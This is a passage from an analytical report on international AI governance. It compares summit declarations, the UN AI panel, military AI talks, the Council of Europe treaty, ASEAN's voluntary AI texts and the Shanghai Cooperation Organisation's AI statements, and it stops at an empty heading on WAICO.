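At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration, and a larger group of ministers signed a text that went further in some respects. The ministers gave examples of severe risk, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or one that evades human oversight, and they planned to develop proposals on thresholds before the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made the strictest promise.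 They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

The Paris Statement covers inclusion, sustainability, labour markets and the concentration of the AI industry, but contains no such thresholds. The two governments that refused it seem to have had different complaints. In his Paris speech, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A stricter text might have satisfied Britain but would presumably have made the United States even less willing to sign.

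The United States rejoined the consensus in New Delhi by endorsing the summit's declaration. The declaration "takes note" of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. At the UN, "takes note" signals neither approval nor disapproval. Michael Kratsios, who directs technology policy at the White House, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because it imposes no obligations on anyone.

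Wider support came with weaker content on safety, but four texts are little evidence that the wider support caused the weakening. The summits also differed in other ways. Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, while India hosted a much larger meeting and wanted to discuss development. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris. Nor does weak content guarantee support, since two countries that had signed at Bletchley did not sign the Paris text. A more cautious reading is that the United States and China have both endorsed a summit text only when it left each of them free to continue as before.

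UNESCO's 2021 recommendation had even wider support. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as the only AI document based on consensus among all the world's recognised countries. That is a slight exaggeration, because the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. China was a member and accepted the recommendation.

### The UN Panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly usually seeks consensus on AI but can vote if that fails. In 2024 it adopted without a vote a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Each government supported the other's resolution.

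In August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and produce an annual summary report, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others that ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The resolution calls for the Panel's report to be presented at the Dialogue, starting with the first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

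The Panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, which makes agreement easier because governments do not have to discuss their armed forces in front of rivals. However, the same frontier model may write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. The Panel can study the model's general capabilities but not the military uses that a rival may fear most.

Opposition became public in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have kept the Panel from starting work, but the Assembly could decide by vote, so the Panel went ahead without the support of the country that builds many of the systems it will assess. The Panel cannot compel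 companies or governments to provide data, so what the leading laboratories are willing to share will limit how much it can learn about them.

Writing in the first issue of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), the Chinese security scholar Li Yan sees the two bodies as a step from ethical appeals towards regular assessment and consultation. Li still considers global governance to be at an early stage. AI systems are moving from laboratories into wars faster than the institutions can respond, and Li blames part of this gap on global governance's gradual, consensus-based way of working. Li proposes letting "small cooperation" drive the "large mechanisms".

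### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Military AI has its own voluntary texts. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under it, states should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, test systems and keep the ability to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

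The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and the second left it out. The United States had already made the same promise elsewhere, so it did not abandon the policy, but the countries that endorsed the second version did not have to take a position on it. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle bilaterally in November 2024.

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was the meeting in The Hague where the Americans presented their declaration. Around sixty countries, including the United States and China, supported its general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and neither the United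 States nor China was among them.

The text from A Coruña was still voluntary. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and sharing information on national oversight. Countries could withhold anything they considered sensitive for national security. These requests are modest but more specific than a general call for responsible use. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty of agreeing on limits as a prisoner's dilemma. Some delegates attributed the loss of support partly to strained relations between the United States and its European allies.

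REAIM therefore fits the suspected trade-off between support and content better than the general summits do. Its subject stayed the same, but as its texts became more detailed, first China and then the United States stopped endorsing them. With only three summits, however, the change of American government could explain the lost support as much as the wording does.

### The Geneva mandate of November 2026

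The talks on autonomous weapons have made limited progress since 2021 because every state has a veto. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations on binding rules at that year's review conference. The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. China wanted new law, but only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave states free to develop them. The conference settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings in 2022.

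The experts delivered elements of an instrument in September 2026, as the 2023 mandate had asked. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then brought a similar proposal to the CCW's next review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly a hundred countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

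The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Negotiators had spent hours of the night on a few words, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The parties have not committed to a treaty or even to formal negotiations on one.

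Since 2021, states have moved from possible measures to elements of an instrument and now to an instrument, but at each step they have left open whether it will bind anyone. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted a missed opportunity. Progress over these five years has been slow, especially given that armies are putting more autonomy into weapons.

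### The binding comparison

The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how much of this slowness comes from the voluntary form. Its negotiators wanted a treaty from the start and included the United States, Japan and Canada as well as European governments. China took no part. The negotiators still had to find wording that every participant could accept, and this weakened the convention. The United States and some others resisted equal rules for public bodies and companies, so each party may choose how to address risks in the private sector. The convention excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security.

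The treaty still requires more than any of the summit declarations. A party must give people access to remedies when an AI system violates their human rights, maintain effective oversight, and report to the other parties within two years of joining. None of these duties applies yet. Golpayegani and colleagues counted eighteen countries and the EU among the signatories in March 2026, but by September only the EU had ratified. The softer rules for companies secured a US signature in 2024, but the United States has not ratified the treaty and so has no obligations under it.

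States negotiating a treaty must therefore bargain over its wording, as they would for a voluntary text, and then secure domestic approval. The comparison has limited relevance to rival states because the convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes the military uses that divide them most.

### Keeping the great powers in the room

In den Bosch defended consensus on the grounds that the CCW brings together states with different security perspectives, technical capabilities and legal approaches. He told the parties in September that the resulting text was nobody's first choice and that every delegation had made difficult concessions. The Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) saw the agreement as evidence that multilateral dialogue can still produce results in a polarised world. Russia, China and the United Kingdom want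 the work to continue under the convention, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

REAIM gives this defence some support. It had no veto, and the United States and China left when they disliked the text in A Coruña, so the principles apply to neither of the two leading AI powers. In Geneva, both remain in the process and have accepted a common definition. If governments one day want a treaty that limits these weapons, they will not first have to persuade Washington and Moscow to attend.

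The critics reply that taking part in the talks lets the major powers prevent any such treaty. After the 2021 conference, the Swiss delegation regretted that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2026, advocacy groups accused Russia in particular of obstruction. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that any deal under the rule is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

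The charge is stronger in some cases than in others. The United States has argued openly for years that existing law suffices and that a non-binding text would help clarify it. That is a disagreement about substance, and a government does not abuse a veto by refusing a treaty it thinks unnecessary. Russia holds a similar view of the law, but in November it also objected to the rules of procedure, and some formal meetings had to be cancelled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. It is hard to see what keeping states in the talks achieved when these disputes held up the work.

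States that want stricter rules could negotiate them outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch points to the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which willing governments concluded that way. Campaigners hope a similar group could again put pressure on other states. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. Autonomy may also be harder to stigmatise than mines, because the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can lie in software that outsiders never see. The seven countries behind the November proposal would probably get a stronger text without the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons might never sign it.

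## ASEAN's voluntary AI framework

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has worked by consensus since five governments founded it in 1967. It now has eleven members, from wealthy Singapore to Laos and Timor-Leste, which are among the poorest countries in Asia. Since 2024 they have adopted a series of non-binding AI texts. None of the members builds frontier AI. Several distrust each other, and the United States and China both want the members' support.

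### Consultation, consensus and the 1976 treaty

Diplomats often describe ASEAN's method with two words from Malay and Indonesian, *musyawarah* (consultation) and *mufakat* (consensus). Officials consult each other in private, drop whatever meets firm resistance and bring ministers a text that everyone can accept. ASEAN's charter, in force since 2008, makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions. If consensus fails, the leaders may choose another way to decide, but they also work by consensus, so a deadlock usually continues at their level. Under economic agreements, some members can go ahead while others join later, provided that all members agree to the arrangement.

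The method can fail in public, as it did in 2012, when ASEAN's foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years. Cambodia, which chaired the meeting and was close to China, would not accept wording on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted.

The Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, signed in 1976, contains the rule of non-interference. Its parties promise to respect each other's sovereignty, settle disputes peacefully and renounce the threat or use of force. The treaty lists freedom from outside "interference, subversion or coercion" and non-interference in internal affairs as separate principles, so the rule against interference seems to apply even without coercion. The treaty also provides for a High Council of ministers to help settle disputes, but the council can act only if all the parties to a dispute agree, and no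 dispute has ever come before it.

The statement of ASEAN's May 2026 summit calls the treaty the "foundational code of conduct" between states in the region (ASEAN, 2026). The treaty is legally binding, unlike the AI texts. A member could therefore cite a treaty to object to outside scrutiny of its AI systems, but only recommendations to support such scrutiny.

ASEAN sometimes makes exceptions to the rule. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the other members agreed with its commander on a five-point plan to end the violence. When he ignored it, they stopped inviting Myanmar's political leaders to summits. The plan is still the basis of ASEAN's policy on Myanmar, and *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (VietnamPlus, 2026) reports that the bloc may gradually restore Myanmar's full participation if the country makes lasting progress. So ASEAN can penalize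 a member politically for breaking a promise, though the penalty has not made Myanmar comply.

### Rivals inside and outside

Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025, although both are bound by the 1976 treaty, which bans the use of force. In November 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, warned that the ceasefire could still collapse unless the two governments negotiate harder (The Star, *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes*, 2026).

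The South China Sea divides the members differently. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei have claims there that conflict with China's, while Cambodia and Laos have no claims and depend heavily on Chinese investment. ASEAN and China have been negotiating a code of conduct for years. VietnamPlus reports that they have finished more than 80 per cent of the work and hope to conclude in 2027, but that the hardest issues remain.

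Outside powers also seek ASEAN's cooperation on AI. China, Russia and the United States have all joined the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation. In the chairman's statement of its summit with the United States, ASEAN (2025) recalled a joint leaders' statement on AI from the year before. China has launched a China-ASEAN AI Centre, which Kao welcomed in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Bernama's *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative*. Back in Shanghai a year later, Kao called for closer coordination with China on standards, capacity-building and safety norms in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026).

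In November 2026, Donald Trump told ASEAN's leaders in Manila that the United States was far ahead in AI and would remain so. Japan announced an AI safety and security partnership with the bloc the same day. HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed* reports both events, but an aggregator compiled it partly by machine, so the details call for some caution.

Voluntary texts suit ASEAN governments because they can sign separate ones with Washington, Beijing and Tokyo without having to reconcile them. A binding regional law would force them to choose definitions and testing standards, and any choice might look like taking sides.

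### What each AI text asks

| Text | Whom it addresses | What it asks | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, February 2024 | Mainly companies, with advice for governments | Apply seven principles and match human oversight to the risk | A working group of officials |
| Expanded Guide on generative AI, January 2025 | Governments and companies | Manage risks such as deepfakes and false answers | The same working group |
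| Defence ministers' statement on AI, February 2025 | Defence ministries | Cooperate and exchange experience on military AI | Further talks among the ministries |
| Declaration on the AI Safety Network, October 2025 | Governments | Share knowledge, coordinate research and support safeguards | A secretariat in Kuala Lumpur |
| Declaration on AI for small firms, November 2026 | Governments | Help small firms adopt AI and strengthen voluntary frameworks | An action plan |

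The 2024 guide is the most practical of these texts. *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) lists its principles as transparency, fairness, security, reliability, privacy, accountability and human centricity. A company is supposed to judge how likely and how severe any harm from its system would be, then decide how much control to leave to people. It might let software recommend films without supervision but have a doctor confirm every diagnosis. For uses between these extremes, a person can watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*, the political scientist Ngo Di Lan considers this risk-based approach highly appropriate because it gives companies flexibility while dealing with the most serious risks.

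However, the company makes the assessment itself and does not have to show it to anyone. The guide covers commercial uses but not military ones. It deals only briefly with the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and the 2025 extension covers them in more detail. The extension recommends incident reporting and independent testing as good practice for governments to encourage, but it does not provide a regional office to receive the reports.

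The defence ministers' statement is the only one of the five about armed forces. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, a Modern Diplomacy article by the political science graduate Kyle Dane Ballogan, quotes an ASEAN text that recognises serious risks from military AI, including "an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence, and lowering the threshold for conflict". But the ministers' statement is about cooperation and does not limit any weapon. Exchanging good practice would do little to show Thailand or Cambodia whether the other side's drones can choose their own targets.

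ASEAN also has a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which tells governments how to put the principles into practice, but its status is unclear. Kao counts it among the texts that ASEAN approved in 2025. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, describes it as released in March of that year but not yet endorsed. The discrepancy matters less than it would for a treaty, because no duty depends on whether ASEAN has endorsed the roadmap.

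The November 2026 declaration on small firms also encourages members to strengthen voluntary frameworks in line with their own laws and to adopt recognised international standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

### A binding agreement with little on AI

ASEAN can make binding rules when its members want them. On 14 November 2026 ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers electronic payments, online consumer protection, data and paperless trade. *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the agreement should enter into force in early 2027. *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) puts this at 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May.

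The agreement includes AI, but apparently only as a subject for cooperation. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), Philippine trade official Allan Gepty says that AI agreements among members usually fall under economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers. Members will negotiate the specific programmes once the agreement takes effect.

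ASEAN's members accepted legal duties on digital trade but kept AI governance mostly voluntary. Digital trade is more of a coordination problem, since each country benefits more from a payment system that works with its neighbours' systems. Members may also be reluctant to accept binding rules on AI because they are unsure what to regulate. Either way, the ASEAN method does not by itself rule out binding law.

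### The AI Safety Network since October 2025

ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, on 26 October 2025. The network is to be voluntary and non-binding and to respect national sovereignty, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, help members develop safeguards and work with universities, companies and civil society. The leaders left the operating rules and sustainable funding to their ministers, and Malaysia is preparing the proposal.

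The launch of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has slipped. In August 2025 officials expected to establish it formally by early 2026, according to Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025). In October Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early the next year, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). By mid-January ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration, and The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) again reported that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. Six months later Kao said in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year".

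Kao mentioned no budget, joint tests or incident reports, and it is unclear whether the formal launch has since taken place. It is also not entirely clear which states are participating, because Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* names ten implementing states and leaves out Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the summit that adopted the declaration.

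A delay of several months is normal for an international office and matters less than the choice of what the secretariat will be able to do. Staff who organise workshops could help Laos or Cambodia write their first guidelines. If they could also test the main commercial models in Khmer, Lao and Burmese and publish where the safeguards fail, they would give members information that few could produce alone. The declaration allows for coordinated research, so such tests would probably need money and access to models more than a new legal mandate.

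Incident reporting would be harder, because a government that tells its neighbours about a failed AI system in a hospital or a bank embarrasses itself and perhaps a company it wants to attract. Since the network is voluntary, the government can stay silent, and nobody else can contradict it.

### The ASEAN Regional Forum

ASEAN also runs one of the few security meetings that the United States, China, Russia and North Korea all attend. The ASEAN Regional Forum began in 1994 and has 27 participants, including India, Pakistan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. It was supposed to progress from confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading a rival, to preventive diplomacy and eventually to resolving conflicts. Three decades later, most of its work is still confidence-building.

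The forum's nearest model for AI comes from computer security. Its participants agreed to set up a directory of contact points so that a government facing a serious cyber incident can find the right official abroad. An AI version would need little more than an agreed description of what counts as an incident and a list of names and telephone numbers. This is mostly a coordination problem, so it can be handled by consensus and without inspectors. The forum does not appear to have extended the directory to AI.

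A directory does not guarantee that anyone will answer a call or tell the truth, though. The forum also gives every member a veto, including North Korea, and its members range from nuclear powers to countries with very small armies. Washington and Beijing will probably prefer a private line for sensitive warnings to each other. The forum could be more useful to the other participants, which may have no private line to either capital and could be caught up in an incident between them.

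### What the haze agreement changed

Southeast Asian states have already tried binding law on one danger that crosses borders, smoke from land fires. Farmers and plantation companies in Indonesia burn forest and drained peatland, mainly on Sumatra and Borneo, because fire is the cheapest way to clear it for palm oil and pulpwood. In dry years the smoke covers Singapore and much of Malaysia for weeks. ASEAN first responded with voluntary plans in 1995 and 1997, and the fires of 1997 and 1998 were among the worst on record.

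In 2002 ASEAN's members signed a treaty, the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution. It requires parties to prevent and monitor fires, exchange information and respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for it. But other states may send help only with the consent of the country where the fires are, and parties settle disputes through consultation and negotiation. The agreement has no court and no penalties. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it has high obligation but very low delegation.

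Six ratifications were enough to bring the treaty into force in 2003. Indonesia, where most of the smoke came from, did not ratify it until 2014, so the treaty did not bind Indonesia for over a decade.

The following year about 2.6 million hectares burned in Indonesia, and the World Bank estimated that the fires cost the country about 16 billion dollars. Large fires returned in 2019. The treaty clearly did not stop the burning, but ratification may still have had some effect. Both years were unusually dry, and rainfall affects the fires from year to year more than any law does. Nobody knows how much would have burned without the treaty.

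Satellites pick up large fires quickly, and a regional weather centre in Singapore publishes their locations, so poor detection was not the main reason. Showing who is responsible is harder because it requires maps of which company controls which land, and Indonesia and Malaysia both cited legal obstacles to publishing theirs. A company can also blame a fire on villagers or on its neighbour.

Even when the culprit is known, an affected state has few ways to respond. A state can answer a broken trade promise by withdrawing its own concessions, but Singapore has no equivalent response to haze. In 2014 it passed a law that allows it to fine companies for causing haze from abroad. The law gave it some power over firms that do business in Singapore, but investigators still needed evidence from Indonesia, whose government objected to the pursuit of its citizens. Other states were therefore fairly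 likely to detect a violation but very unlikely to act on it.

After 2015, Indonesia restricted the clearing of peatland and set up an agency to restore drained areas. It had strong domestic reasons to act, since its own people breathed the worst of the smoke. Legal duty may have helped officials who already wanted these measures, but it seems a less likely cause than the disaster.

The case gives little support to either side of the argument about soft law. The voluntary plans of the 1990s failed, and the treaty mostly failed too. Whether commitments were binding made little visible difference while governments withheld evidence of who was responsible and had no good response to a breach. AI would be harder to police in one respect, because a dangerous model produces no visible sign comparable to smoke, and satellite images may reveal a data centre but not what is running inside it.

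### The case for binding rules

Ballogan wants ASEAN's members to negotiate a binding AI agreement. He cites the haze treaty, which does prove that they can accept binding obligations but is a poor precedent for his purpose. His better argument is about the members least prepared for AI, which are Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste. He fears that voluntary guides will leave them behind while disinformation and cyberattacks cross their borders. He proposes learning from the European Union's AI Act, which phases in its duties and provides technical help. A treaty with later deadlines for poorer members would partly answer the objection that they are not ready.

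Under the European law, the European Commission can investigate and fine the largest AI developers, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. ASEAN has neither a regulator nor a court with such powers, and the treaty would not create either. ASEAN's members would have to enforce it themselves, including those that can least afford to.

Trajano, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, sees the same weakness and proposes starting with national law. In a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, she argues that Singapore has the technical ability to pass binding rules and that other members could align with them later. She says clear laws would close gaps that bad actors exploit, help settle disputes and reassure investors. No ASEAN member had a dedicated AI law when she wrote in September 2025, but Vietnam passed one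 that December.

This route does not require consensus, because Singapore can legislate on its own. But Trajano explains that it has held back because flexible rules have kept it attractive to companies and made it easier to cooperate with countries as different as Australia and Rwanda. If strict rules drove developers to a neighbour, Singapore would lose their business without persuading other countries to follow its example.

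Ngo more narrowly proposes a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk uses, particularly military ones. He accepts that members would find this far harder to agree on than voluntary guidance. It would cover the subject on which they have the most reason to distrust each other, so unverified promises would be worth the least there.

### The case for flexibility

Chua and colleagues drew on six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025 to recommend that members harmonise their approaches without imposing uniform rules. For instance, two countries could accept the same safety test, even if one requires it by law and the other only recommends it. Their case rests partly on the poor data, weak cybersecurity and shortage of skilled officials they found across the region. A government with these problems can ratify a demanding treaty without being able to carry it out.

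The evidence on capacity can support both being patient with weak administrations and not waiting for them. *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026) describes two ASEAN Foundation studies, which found that digital and institutional capacity was uneven and that people were adopting AI faster than they were learning to use it responsibly. In Vietnam, almost 90 per cent of students reported using generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training.

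An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, defends the voluntary approach because it lets members catch up without premature regulation. But the article warns that members' policies could diverge as some follow European rules and others American or Chinese ones. To prevent this, it proposes national AI offices, money and technical help for the weaker members, and a regional mechanism to review whether governments apply the principles.

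The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Trajano would wait until countries are ready before binding them, and the Lowy article wants someone to check voluntary promises. Regular review looks like the more useful next step, because without it nobody can tell whether the guides have changed anything, and negotiators would have little idea which duties members could meet. It would not be entirely new, since members already let a regional office in Singapore, shared with China, Japan and South Korea, assess their economies and publish its findings. They have a financial reason to cooperate, because the same countries maintain a fund for currency crises. An AI review might need a similar incentive, such as technical help for participating governments.

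### Rules for AI built elsewhere

ASEAN's members are largely customers for frontier AI, which they get mostly from companies in the United States and China. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, considers it unrealistic for most states to own every layer of the technology. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines has insisted that the region should not "just be customers to the AI revolution", according to *Philippines Advances Digital Trade and Energy Cooperation Under ASEAN Chairship* (Daily Tribune, 2026).

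If all eleven ASEAN members promised not to train AI systems above a certain size, they would give up almost nothing, and the United States and China would have no less to fear from each other. The members' high compliance would be an example of what Downs and colleagues call a promise without depth. Like Singapore during the smoke haze, they would also have no equivalent restraint to withdraw if one of the great powers broke its own promise.

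ASEAN members have more influence over how foreign companies use AI in the region. Their combined population of about 700 million gives developers a reason to meet a common testing standard, if the members can agree on one. Some members also host data centres that foreign companies rent. In 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips, which could give it information about where compute goes. These measures could make companies more careful and the chip trade more visible, but members still could not see what happens inside laboratories in California or Beijing.

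At the United Nations in September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Such an institution would need the United States and China to cooperate. ASEAN's members can encourage that cooperation but have little power to compel it.

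## The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike ASEAN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) has a member that builds frontier AI. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan founded it in 2001 as a security body, mainly to counter what they call terrorism, separatism and extremism. India and Pakistan joined in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. The SCO began working on AI only recently. China has since promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a separate body with wider membership that deals only with AI.

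### Rivals with a veto

Some of the SCO's members are enemies. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border in 2020, and at least 24 of them died. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days.

The SCO's charter includes non-interference among its principles. Members decide by consensus, but any member can record its own opinion or stay out of a joint project without blocking it for the others. The only exception to consensus is that a member cannot block its own suspension or expulsion.

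In June 2025 the SCO defence ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because India rejected a draft that did not mention an attack on tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. At the Tianjin summit that September, the leaders condemned this attack and two in Pakistan without blaming any government. India and Pakistan could both sign because neither had to accept the other's version of events. The leaders handle China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme differently, by listing in their declarations the members that support it, which do not include India.

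These governments can accept more intrusive arrangements when they want them. In 1997, before the SCO existed, China, Russia and three Central Asian neighbours agreed to limit their forces near their shared borders and to let each other inspect those forces.

### Information as a security threat

Western governments usually understand cybersecurity as protecting computers, networks and data. The SCO's founders also included the content that travels over them. Their 2009 agreement on international information security, a binding treaty, lists six threats. Some, such as cybercrime and terrorism, were uncontroversial. But the list also includes information that harms another state's political and social system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" life, a category that could cover a foreign news site. Another listed threat is the use of a dominant position in the information space against other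 countries, which could apply to an American technology company.

The treaty does not oblige a party to hand over information if disclosing it could harm national interests. Each government judges its own interests, so a neighbour could demand little information.

In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft of a voluntary code of conduct for information security. States would promise not to use information technology for hostile acts and to help curb information that undermines other countries' stability. Western governments objected that this would legitimise censorship. The six founders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation submitted a revised code in 2015. They dropped the wording about harm to a country's spiritual and cultural environment, added that people have the same rights online as offline, and kept broad exceptions for national security and public order.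 The revised code also included a promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs.

The General Assembly adopted neither code. The 2015 version proposed a voluntary exchange of information about national security strategies, which would have been a modest confidence-building measure. Researchers have separately compared the members' internet-sovereignty laws to see whether they have converged.

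### The AI texts from Tianjin and Bishkek

The SCO's leaders adopted a separate statement on AI at Tianjin on 1 September 2025 and included some paragraphs on AI in their general declaration. A year later in Bishkek, they adopted 28 documents, several of which concern AI or computing, according to CADE Project's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security*. The main measures fall into three groups:

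| | Tianjin, 2025 | Bishkek, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity-building** | Train specialists, expand university exchanges and share research results | China announced an AI application centre and 100 technology projects over three years |
| **Shared infrastructure** | Connect AI infrastructure and fund projects voluntarily, partly through the members' banks | A concept for regional data centres and computing capacity |
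| **Safety** | Guard jointly against AI risks and coordinate governance rules and technical standards | Prevent uses of AI that harm people or threaten security, territorial integrity or sovereignty |

In the unofficial English version on Geopolitechs, neither Tianjin text requires a government or company to disclose anything. The leaders promise to improve the "transparency" of AI, but they list it with reliability and fairness as a quality of the technology. A government can support more transparent AI without telling its neighbours which systems its army or police use. CADE Project mentions no disclosure duty in the Bishkek package either.

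The version on Geopolitechs lists nine member states as issuing the AI statement and omits India. This could be a translation error. If the omission is accurate, the SCO handled AI as it handles the Belt and Road, with India staying out while the others went ahead. The general declaration attributes its paragraphs on AI to the member states as a whole. These paragraphs include the principle that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, which India would have little reason to oppose.

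The measures on infrastructure could have more practical effect than those on safety. Several members have few advanced chips, so a shared data centre would give their universities and companies computing power they could not easily afford alone. It would also make them dependent on the host country, which could see who was using the centre and might be able to cut them off. So far the members have approved only a concept, and would still have to agree on where to build the centre, who pays for it and whose law applies to the data.

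The Bishkek wording on safety resembles the older texts on information. In the tradition of the 2009 treaty, a threat to sovereignty could be an AI system that attacks a power grid or a chatbot that criticises the government. Territorial integrity is just as hard to define. A map of Kashmir that satisfies India will look like a threat to Pakistan's claims, and vice versa.

SCO members do share some sensitive information through the organisation's counter-terrorism office in Tashkent, which collects their data on suspected terrorists, separatists and extremists. They have no similar office for collecting reports of dangerous AI failures. All of them expect to benefit from catching people who threaten their governments, but reporting AI failures risks embarrassment, as it does in ASEAN.

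### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a statement of Chinese policy that other countries can endorse, so it has no legal force. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, traces WAICO to two of the Initiative's principles: respecting national sovereignty in the use of AI and developing AI as a global public good under the UN.

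The sovereignty principle applies to suppliers as well as governments, so a company that provides AI abroad should obey the laws of the country where it sells. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs, which continues the approach of the 2015 code. It also objects to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China the day before the announcement.

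The initiative is more specific about safety than the SCO's texts. It calls for risk-based testing and assessment, for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for keeping AI under human control. It also supports discussion at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. But it does not specify who would review AI systems, or give states a right to see each other's test results.

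### How WAICO was set up

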